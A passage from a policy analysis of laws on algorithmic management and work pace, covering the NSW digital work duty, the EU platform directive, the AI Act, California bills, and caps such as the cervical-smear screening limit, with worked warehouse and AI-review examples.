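The act became law on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for developing guidelines on union access have started. The rest, including the duties on employers, cannot start until at least a month after SafeWork NSW publishes those guidelines. The regulator planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by a public consultation of four to six weeks. It appears not to have published the guidelines by early December 2026, so the duties do not yet apply.

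The delay was partly a political compromise. Parliament accepted opposition parties' changes to the timing and the obligations, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*. As a result, employers' duties depend on guidelines about a different part of the act. Meanwhile, employers still have their older general duty to keep workers safe, which SafeWork NSW says already covers the risks of digital work systems.

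The law firm Holding Redlich expects the regulator to begin by educating employers and issuing improvement notices once the new duties start. SafeWork NSW has promised about 20 specialist inspectors for psychological risks, whose work will include digital systems. The minister must review the act after a year, and also if Australia's model safety laws come to cover the same matters. A national review published in October 2026 called for an AI strategy that covers work allocation and intensity, according to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026).

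### The EU's ban on undue pressure

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work comes closer to regulating pace. It bans digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems in any way that puts undue pressure on platform workers or endangers their health and safety. Platforms must evaluate the risks of these systems (including accidents, strain and stress), check that the safeguards are adequate, and take preventive measures.

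The directive does not define "undue pressure", and it sets no minimum time for a trip, unlike Shanghai's industry rules. But platforms hold data that could help an inspector judge the pressure on riders. The inspector could take 1,000 past orders and calculate how long each would have taken a rider who obeyed every speed limit and red light. If that rider would have been late on 300 of them, the deadlines are too short for a large share of the work. How much pressure this creates depends on what happens to late riders.

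Platforms must also evaluate the effects of automated decisions on working conditions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms need enough trained staff with the authority to override the software, and only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of significant decisions and have a human review them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) emphasises these rights. For pace, the regular evaluation matters more than the review of single decisions, because a courier who successfully contests a suspension for lateness gets the account back but will face the same deadlines.

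The ban on undue pressure and the duty to evaluate safety risks protect only people in an employment relationship, while the rules on human oversight and explanations also cover self-employed couriers. To limit false self-employment, the directive presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Under the directive, but not the New South Wales act, a courier may therefore have to win a dispute about their employment status to be protected from an unsafe deadline.

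### Four countries on time

A directive generally has to become national law before workers can use it against a private company. The deadline for this was 2 December 2026, and only four of the 27 member states met it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three.

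About half of the other countries were debating bills, and France was still drafting one. Germany had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Germany's upper house had asked the government to go further than the directive by requiring food delivery platforms to employ couriers directly. Direct employment would bring more couriers under the ban on undue pressure, but the request is not binding.

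Warehouse pickers and most other employees are outside the directive because they don't find their work through a platform. They rely on the EU's general safety law of 1989, which requires employers to adapt work to the individual and to reduce the harm from monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. That law therefore covers machine pacing, but only in general terms.

### The AI Act and the request for a wider law

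The EU's AI Act applies to all employers, not only platforms. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Companies that sell such systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign competent staff to this oversight, keep logs, and tell workers and their representatives about a system before using it.

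These rules could expose a dangerous pace, but they don't limit pace, and they don't cover much of the software that sets it. The act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, as much disciplinary software does. A forecasting model that sets the number of pickers on a shift is AI, but it may not count as high-risk because it doesn't judge individuals. The rules would cover a model that scores each picker and assigns tasks based on the scores.

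The rules for high-risk employment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workplaces, with rules on transparency, human oversight and safety. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and it appears not to have done so by early December 2026. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* presents its work on the subject as guidance, which employers would be free to ignore.

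### California's vetoed bill

In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", by Senator Jerry McNerney, but it did not become law. It would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems for decisions about their jobs. Employers could not have disciplined or dismissed someone based solely on such a system, and a human would have had to look at other evidence too. A low-ranked picker would have had a better chance of explaining the ranking, but the employer could have kept the same target.

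Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about misuse, but objected that the notice requirements were unfocused and would apply to businesses using even the most harmless tools. He also thought the restrictions on employers were too broad, and wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked first.

Those regulations give workers some rights to notice and information from January 2027, including when software allocates their work. But they apply only if the software replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. If a manager looks at a worker's idle time and excuses some of the minutes, as one did at Amazon, that might be enough to exempt a warning from the rules. The governor's objection to broad notices is reasonable, since workers would learn little from a notice about every scheduling tool. The objection is weaker against human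 review of dismissals, because such reviews affect far fewer decisions.

McNerney introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. It again concentrated on discipline and dismissal rather than the targets workers have to meet. It is unclear whether the bill became law, but California's warehouse quota law applies either way.

### Employers' objections

Employers say they can't tell what duties this general require of them. In *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, Business NSW calls for the guidelines to define terms such as "excessive monitoring". The law firm Hamilton Locke noted in *NSW Government proposes new Digital Work System Duty to the WHS Act* that neither the minister's speech nor the official explanation of the bill gave much guidance on the scope of the duty.

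Safety law often uses general duties because one number can't suit every job. Handling 350 paperbacks an hour, for example, is different work from handling 350 boxes of tiles. The objection is still reasonable, because an employer can't easily tell whether a target is lawful until a regulator or court has judged a similar one. The NSW Government says the guidelines will clarify everyone's rights and obligations, but the only topic the act requires them to cover is union access, so they may never explain what makes a workload excessive.

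Union access has drawn the angriest response. Business NSW's *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026) warned that union officials could get into scheduling software and company emails. The law firm Lander & Rogers adds that these systems may contain trade secrets or personal data that an employer has a legal duty to protect, and that an official may need little evidence to suspect a breach.

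The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* replies that the act ties access to safety concerns and does not let unions inspect sensitive technology at will. The state's existing penalties for misusing inspection powers also apply. In a dispute over pace, an official would mostly need the targets, the time logs and the rules for discipline. An employer could usually supply these without revealing source code or customers' details, and stating this in guidelines would answer much of the objection.

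A third complaint is that existing law already covers these risks. Celia Antonovsky, who chairs the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, criticised the bill because fatigue and psychological injury are the same whether a human or a machine assigns the task, according to Mondaq's *Michael Byrnes is quoted in the article*. She is right, and a supervisor with a stopwatch can set just as harmful a pace. But the act leaves the general duty in place for human managers. If that duty already covers software, an employer who complies with it should have little extra to do except record the four risks and help inspectors.

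Supporters think employers will check the software if the act names it. The SDA, the union for shop and warehouse workers, welcomed the act because many of its members worry about "unsustainable work rates" (*Shop and warehouse workers welcome new digital safety laws*). Whether an explicit duty changes those rates will depend on enforcement.

### No test cases yet

No enforcement case appears to have tested what these laws require about pace. The New South Wales duties have not started, the AI Act's employment rules don't apply until December 2027, and SB 7 never became law. The national laws implementing the directive are too new to have produced a ruling on undue pressure.

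Regulators have also used older data protection law against similar software. One example is the French case against Amazon. In another, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Glovo's Italian subsidiary €5 million in 2024, partly over automated systems that managed its riders. Such cases can force a company to explain a score or stop collecting some data. But the legal question is whether the company handled personal information lawfully, and a company can do that while still setting a deadline that no careful rider could meet.

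## Would a limit on pace work where software manages the job?

A limit on pace could work in jobs where people repeat similar tasks and software already counts them, such as warehouse picking. The rule would have to cap how much each person does, because an employer can obey a cap on machine speed and still give each person more work by cutting staff. Mixed and mental work is harder to cap, but laboratories in the United States may not let anyone check more than 100 cervical smears by hand in a day, and a converted version of that limit applies to people who check them with AI. Nobody appears to have tried a similar cap in a warehouse or office where software sets the pace.

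### Five kinds of rule

Each design requires someone to measure something different, and each leaves employers a way to comply without slowing anyone down:

| Design | What someone must measure | Who checks | How to comply without slowing anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on machine speed | Items passing one point per minute | An inspector with a watch | Put fewer people on the line |
| Cap on work per person | Each person's items and hours | An inspector with the employer's logs | Count several items as one |
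| Ban on quotas | Whether output affects discipline or pay | A regulator that reads disciplinary records | Cut staff and let the backlog set the pace |
| Disclosure with protected breaks | The stated target and the time allowed for breaks | Workers, who can complain to a regulator | Announce the existing target |
| Duty of care | The risk to health and the cost of reducing it | Safety inspectors and courts | Argue that a slower pace is impracticable |

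Either kind of cap also does nothing if lawmakers set it above the current pace.

A staffing minimum is one way to cap work per person. California has required a minimum number of nurses per patient in hospitals since 2004. *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* reports that twelve other states later chose staffing committees or disclosure instead, and it describes the research on whether more nurses improve patients' outcomes as inconclusive. Taiwan made hospitals disclose their patient–nurse ratios every month from 2017, then added a ratio to its hospital standards in 2019, according to *Exploring the Association Between Patient–Nurse Ratio and Nurses' Occupational Stressors*.

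The effect of a ban on quotas depends on how broadly the law defines them. California's *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7* also forbids pharmacy chains to communicate an illegal quota through contractors or third parties, so a chain could not avoid the ban by having a software supplier display the target. But UFCW's *SB 362 What is a Quota* (2023) alleges that many employers are trying to get round the law with benchmarks that may or may not count as quotas. The union has an interest in the dispute, but the risk is real, because a manager can praise and criticise people by their output without ever naming a required number.

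### What made the line-speed cap workable

Three things make a line-speed cap easy to enforce. One speed applies to everyone on the line, and anyone can time it. People agree on what counts as one chicken, even though birds differ in weight. And FSIS already has inspectors on the line during every shift.

Work managed by software lacks most of these advantages. Each picker may have a different rate, and only the employer's logs show it. An inspector with access to the logs could search for anyone who had gone over a cap. But labour agencies don't station staff in warehouses, and when California's labor commissioner asked employers for their quotas, most did not reply.

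If a target changes every hour, the law has to specify what period the cap covers. A cap of 300 items an hour, averaged over a shift, would allow 400 an hour in the first half and 200 in the second. Applying the cap to each hour would prevent this, but would also stop a picker from working a little faster to rest later. A law could combine a limit for the whole shift with a somewhat higher limit for any single hour.

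Mixed tasks need a conversion rate. Suppose the law allows 2,700 light items or 1,350 heavy ones in a shift. The inspector adds up the share of each limit that a person has used:

share used = light items ÷ 2,700 + heavy items ÷ 1,350

Someone who picks 1,800 light items and 400 heavy ones has used 0.67 + 0.30, or about 96% of the allowance.

If a target is only a rank, the law has no number to limit. A cap on the work people actually do avoids this problem. In the earlier example of ten pickers, whose average climbed as the slowest lost their jobs, a cap of 250 items an hour would have kept the average from passing 250. The slowest picker could still lose their job, so a cap doesn't remove the fear of coming last.

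### A cap that already covers people who check AI

In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that cheap laboratories gave people who screened cervical smears an incentive to rush. Some screeners had quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Congress passed a law on laboratory quality the following year, and its rules limit a screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. Someone who screens for four hours may check up to 50.

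Under the rules, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", as quoted by ASCT (2012), a professional society for screeners. Each laboratory must also set a limit for each screener based on their accuracy and review it every six months. New York counts slides examined at all of a screener's workplaces, so taking a second job doesn't raise the limit. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health proposed, in *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), raising the state's stricter limit for cervical slides from 80 to 100 while still counting slides across workplaces.

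New technology forced regulators to redefine the unit. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a device that directs the screener to suspicious parts of a slide, and set its limit at 200 slides a day. Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed for years about how to count a slide that also needed a full check by hand. In 2010 the agencies settled on a formula. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* applies the same conversion to an AI system that shows the screener a gallery of suspicious cells:

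workload = 0.5 × AI-assisted reviews + 1 × manual reviews + 1.5 × slides reviewed both ways

The total may not exceed 100. A screener who uses only the AI gallery may review 200 slides in eight hours, or one every 144 seconds. If a fifth of the slides also need a full manual check, the screener reaches the limit at 142 slides. The formula therefore allows extra time for doubtful cases, unlike a plain count of finished slides.

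The conversion may be too generous. Paxton reports that most studies of the older devices found they raised productivity by 30% to 50%, which would justify a limit of 130 to 150 slides rather than 200. For the AI system, the FDA compared 12 screeners whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds and found almost no relation between speed and the share of abnormal slides they caught. But as with the radiologists who chose their own pace, this comparison doesn't show what would happen if an employer made a slow screener speed up.

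Other evidence suggests that time matters, at least for manual screening. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites research by Elsheikh and colleagues in which cutting the time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7 raised false negatives from 3.8% to 7.0%. The manual cap allows an average of 4.8 minutes a slide over a full day. A screener taking 3.7 minutes would screen about 130 slides in eight hours, so the cap prevents anyone from keeping that pace all day. It may be partly luck that the cap is low enough to do this, since a pathologist Paxton interviewed says officials chose the original numbers without any scientific backing.

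The same pathologist, Ann Moriarty, considers the cap one of the main reasons that screening has improved since 1988, although other quality rules were introduced with it. Enforcement has been patchy. Robert Bredt, who inspects laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum, which suggests that few laboratories adjust the limit to the individual. He had never found a laboratory that had noticed a breach itself. When inspectors find a breach, the laboratory must recheck every slide the person screened that day. This can undo some of the harm and makes screening too fast unprofitable.

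### Why software could make a cap easier to enforce

The poultry researchers had to film 480 workers to learn how fast each one worked. A warehouse system records similar information about every worker on every shift, so an inspector could check a whole year instead of a few days. The inspector could also use the records to see whether rates jump when colleagues are absent.

Software can also apply a cap while people work. When a picker reaches the limit, the program could stop assigning items, much as Meituan's app logs riders out after 12 hours of deliveries. Laboratories often missed breaches because someone had to combine slide counts and hours with a calculator, but a program can do this continuously.

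The logs, however, show how many items a worker handled but not how hard the worker gripped them, and they miss work done under a colleague's login. Precise records of one thing can also shift the pressure to another. After electronic logs made it harder for American truckers to hide extra hours, they drove faster.

### Ways round a cap

Employers could redefine the unit of work. Suppose the limit is 300 items an hour for each picker, and the warehouse starts scanning some pairs as one item. A picker could then handle 200 single items and 100 pairs, moving 400 items while the log shows 300. Regulators would have to define the unit by what the worker handles and check samples of the log against video.

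An employer gains less from cutting staff under a cap per person than under a cap on machine speed, because the total work allowed falls with the number of workers. But the employer could add tasks that don't count toward the cap, such as packing or clearing jams between picks. It could also pressure workers through a measure the law doesn't limit, such as customer ratings. A combined limit for all tasks would prevent some of this, though each new task would need its own rate for converting it into a common unit.

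A pace limit would also be harder to set for mental work. ACGIH's limit lets an inspector judge how hard a job is on the hands, but no equivalent exists for attention or judgement. The cap on smears is meant to protect patients and isn't based on the strain on screeners. According to *Nurses' Working Conditions*, hospitals made a similar objection to nurse ratios, saying there was too little data to set a credible minimum. California set its ratios anyway. A rough cap can still prevent extreme workloads, but a regulator would struggle to defend the exact number in court.

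### A warehouse picker under each rule

All the figures in this example are invented. Ten people each pick from a shared belt for nine hours a day. Together they handle 31,500 items a day, or 350 an hour each. An ergonomist finds an average hand-activity score of 1.10 at that pace and 1.00 at 300 items an hour.

| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The belt may carry 3,000 items an hour | Each picker handles 300, but if the employer keeps only eight people, each handles 375 |
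| Nobody may pick more than 300 items an hour | The warehouse needs 12 pickers for the same volume |
| No quotas | A picker who does 280 an hour keeps the job, but if two people are absent, the rest must average 438 to finish the orders |
| Disclosure with protected breaks | Each picker gets the target in writing and credit for restroom trips, but still picks at 350 an hour |
| Duty of care | The employer must look for practicable ways to lower the score of 1.10 |

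The cap per person is the only one of these rules that guarantees a slower pace. It would also be the most expensive if the employer could make the job easier in another way. Under a duty of care, the employer might instead raise the containers to waist height or supply lighter ones. If either change cut peak force by 10%, the score would fall to 0.99 with no change in pace.

A law could combine the two rules. The cap would apply by default, but an employer could exceed it once an ergonomist had measured a score below 1.0 at the faster pace. That would reward employers for making the work easier. The ergonomist could not depend on the employer for their next contract, and would have to measure again whenever the goods or equipment changed.

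### A person who checks AI output

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an insurer uses AI to draft decisions on claims. Ten reviewers each spend seven hours a day checking the drafts, with a target of 40 an hour, or 90 seconds each. Of the 2,800 drafts a day, 5% contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 80% of these errors at 40 drafts an hour and 90% at 30.

The effect of a cap of 30 an hour depends on what the insurer does with the drafts its reviewers no longer have time to read:

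| Arrangement | Drafts reviewed | Drafts sent without review | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, ten reviewers | 2,800 | 0 | 28 |
| Cap, ten reviewers | 2,100 | 700 | about 46 |
| Cap, 14 reviewers | 2,800 | 0 | 14 |

If the insurer sends the extra 700 drafts without review, the cap makes the reviewers' work easier but raises the number of errors by almost two thirds. The software company that He and colleagues studied similarly let more changes through without human review after a large increase in AI-written code. A cap on review work therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that a person review each case. Cervical screening has such a requirement, since the FDA allows the AI only as an aid to qualified staff.

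The other four rules would do less for these reviewers. Capping how fast the AI writes would not help, because it could write the drafts overnight. Capping how many drafts reach the reviewers each day would slow the work only if the insurer kept all ten reviewers. With seven, each would have to check 43 drafts an hour to get through 2,100 a day.

A ban on quotas would let a reviewer spend five minutes on a difficult claim without fear of a warning, although a growing queue might still push everyone to hurry. With a disclosure rule, reviewers would know about the 90-second pace, but it would not change. A duty of care would require the insurer to consider stress and fatigue but would not specify how many drafts are too many. If the duty covered only workers' health, it might also leave out mistakes that harm only customers.

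A draft is a much less stable unit than a slide. One may be half a page and another 40 pages, and the AI may write longer ones next year. The insurer could set conversion rates by secretly putting drafts with known errors into the queue, varying the time allowed, and recording how many errors reviewers caught for each type of claim. This test would measure accuracy rather than health, but it would give the cap a better basis than the smear limit had.

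### What scholars propose

Legal scholars have mostly proposed rules for the software and its decisions. Todolí-Signes (2021), in *Making Algorithms Safe for Workers*, compares software with human supervisors, who need training in risk prevention. He argues that employers should have specialists assess the risks and program the software to account for them, and that employers should not use software to direct workers if it can't do this.

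This idea could apply directly to the calculation that sets a warehouse's pace. In the earlier example of a warehouse missing two of its eight pickers, the other six each had to pick 400 items an hour. With a safety limit of 330 an hour, the software would assign them 9,900 of the 12,000 items and prompt the manager to find more people or ship the rest later.

*Análisis de los riesgos laborales asociados a un algoritmo* (Todolí Signes, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, adds that the software should adapt to each worker's real capabilities. Under a uniform cap, a pace that suits a strong picker may injure a weaker one. But individual limits would require data on people's strength and health, which can conflict with the paper's other aim of protecting workers' privacy. They might also encourage employers to hire only those who could work fastest.

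Adams-Prassl et al. (2023) published a broader blueprint for regulating algorithmic management, which aims to reduce invasions of privacy, give workers more information and restore human control over decisions. An updated version by Adams-Prassl (2026), in *Regulating AI at Work*, offers eight policy options, including a ban on automated dismissal and a right to decisions based on accurate facts. None of them limits the pace of work. These two protections might do little for a picker dismissed by a human manager for missing a dangerous target, if the record of the miss was accurate.

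The most relevant option is a yearly impact assessment that covers accidents, ergonomic risks and psychological strain. Employers would publish it and give the full version to regulators and workers' representatives. An employer could still report that its pickers exceed a recommended limit and change nothing. But assessments from hundreds of warehouses would give a regulator much of the information it needs to set a cap.

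Aude Cefaliello, Phoebe Moore and Robert Donoghue want to go further, with a separate EU law. According to Adams-Prassl's summary of their article, they object that European rules concentrate on how companies design software and neglect the risks that appear when employers use it. Their objection also applies to assessing pace-setting software only once, because the software might look safe with a full staff and become dangerous when two people call in sick.

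Zoe Adams and Johanna Wenckebach argue that workers' representatives should share in decisions about the software, and emphasise the limits of law imposed from above. This approach suits limits on pace because the people doing the work will quickly notice if the employer redefines an item or adds a task that doesn't count. It offers less to workers without effective representatives, including most warehouse workers in the United States.

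Occupational health researchers have also taken up the subject. PEROSH (2025), a network of European research institutes for workplace safety, warns that algorithmic management can intensify the pace of work and limit workers' autonomy. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026), an editorial in a Scandinavian health journal, calls it an emerging safety challenge. Lawyers can design a cap but can't say how high it should be, and these researchers could help provide the missing evidence.

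### Higher costs and faster automation

The main economic objection to a cap is that it makes labour more expensive. If each of the ten pickers costs a hypothetical $25 an hour, picking an item costs 7.1 cents at 350 items an hour and 8.3 cents under a cap of 300. A robot that picks for 8 cents an item would be more expensive than the pickers without the cap but cheaper with it, so some pickers might lose their jobs.

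Supporters of a cap can answer that the current price of picking leaves out part of its cost. An employer may pay for treatment and some lost wages through workers' compensation insurance, but injured workers, their families, health insurers and taxpayers bear much of the rest. In 2015 OSHA estimated that workers' compensation covered about a fifth of the cost of work injuries in the United States. An employer that counts only its own costs will therefore choose a faster pace than it would if it paid for all the harm.

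This reply justifies making employers pay more of the cost, but it doesn't show that every cap is worth having. With a cap of 300 items an hour, the warehouse would need 15 more hours of picking a day, which would cost about $94,000 over a year of 250 working days. Before the cap, the ten pickers worked 22,500 hours a year, which would lead to about 0.7 recorded injuries at Amazon's 2024 rate of 6.2 per 100 full-time workers. If the cap prevented a third of those and each injury cost $50,000, it would save about $12,000 a year, of which perhaps $2,300 would go to the employer.

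In this example, the cap costs far more than it saves by preventing recorded injuries. Counting unrecorded injuries, pain, and the cost of replacing people who quit would narrow the gap, but they would have to be large to close it. The same cap would pay for itself at the injury rate recorded at Amazon's Spokane warehouse, 27 per 100 workers, if the average injury cost about $93,000. Regulators would therefore have a better case for capping the pace of the most dangerous jobs than for applying one cap to all warehouses.
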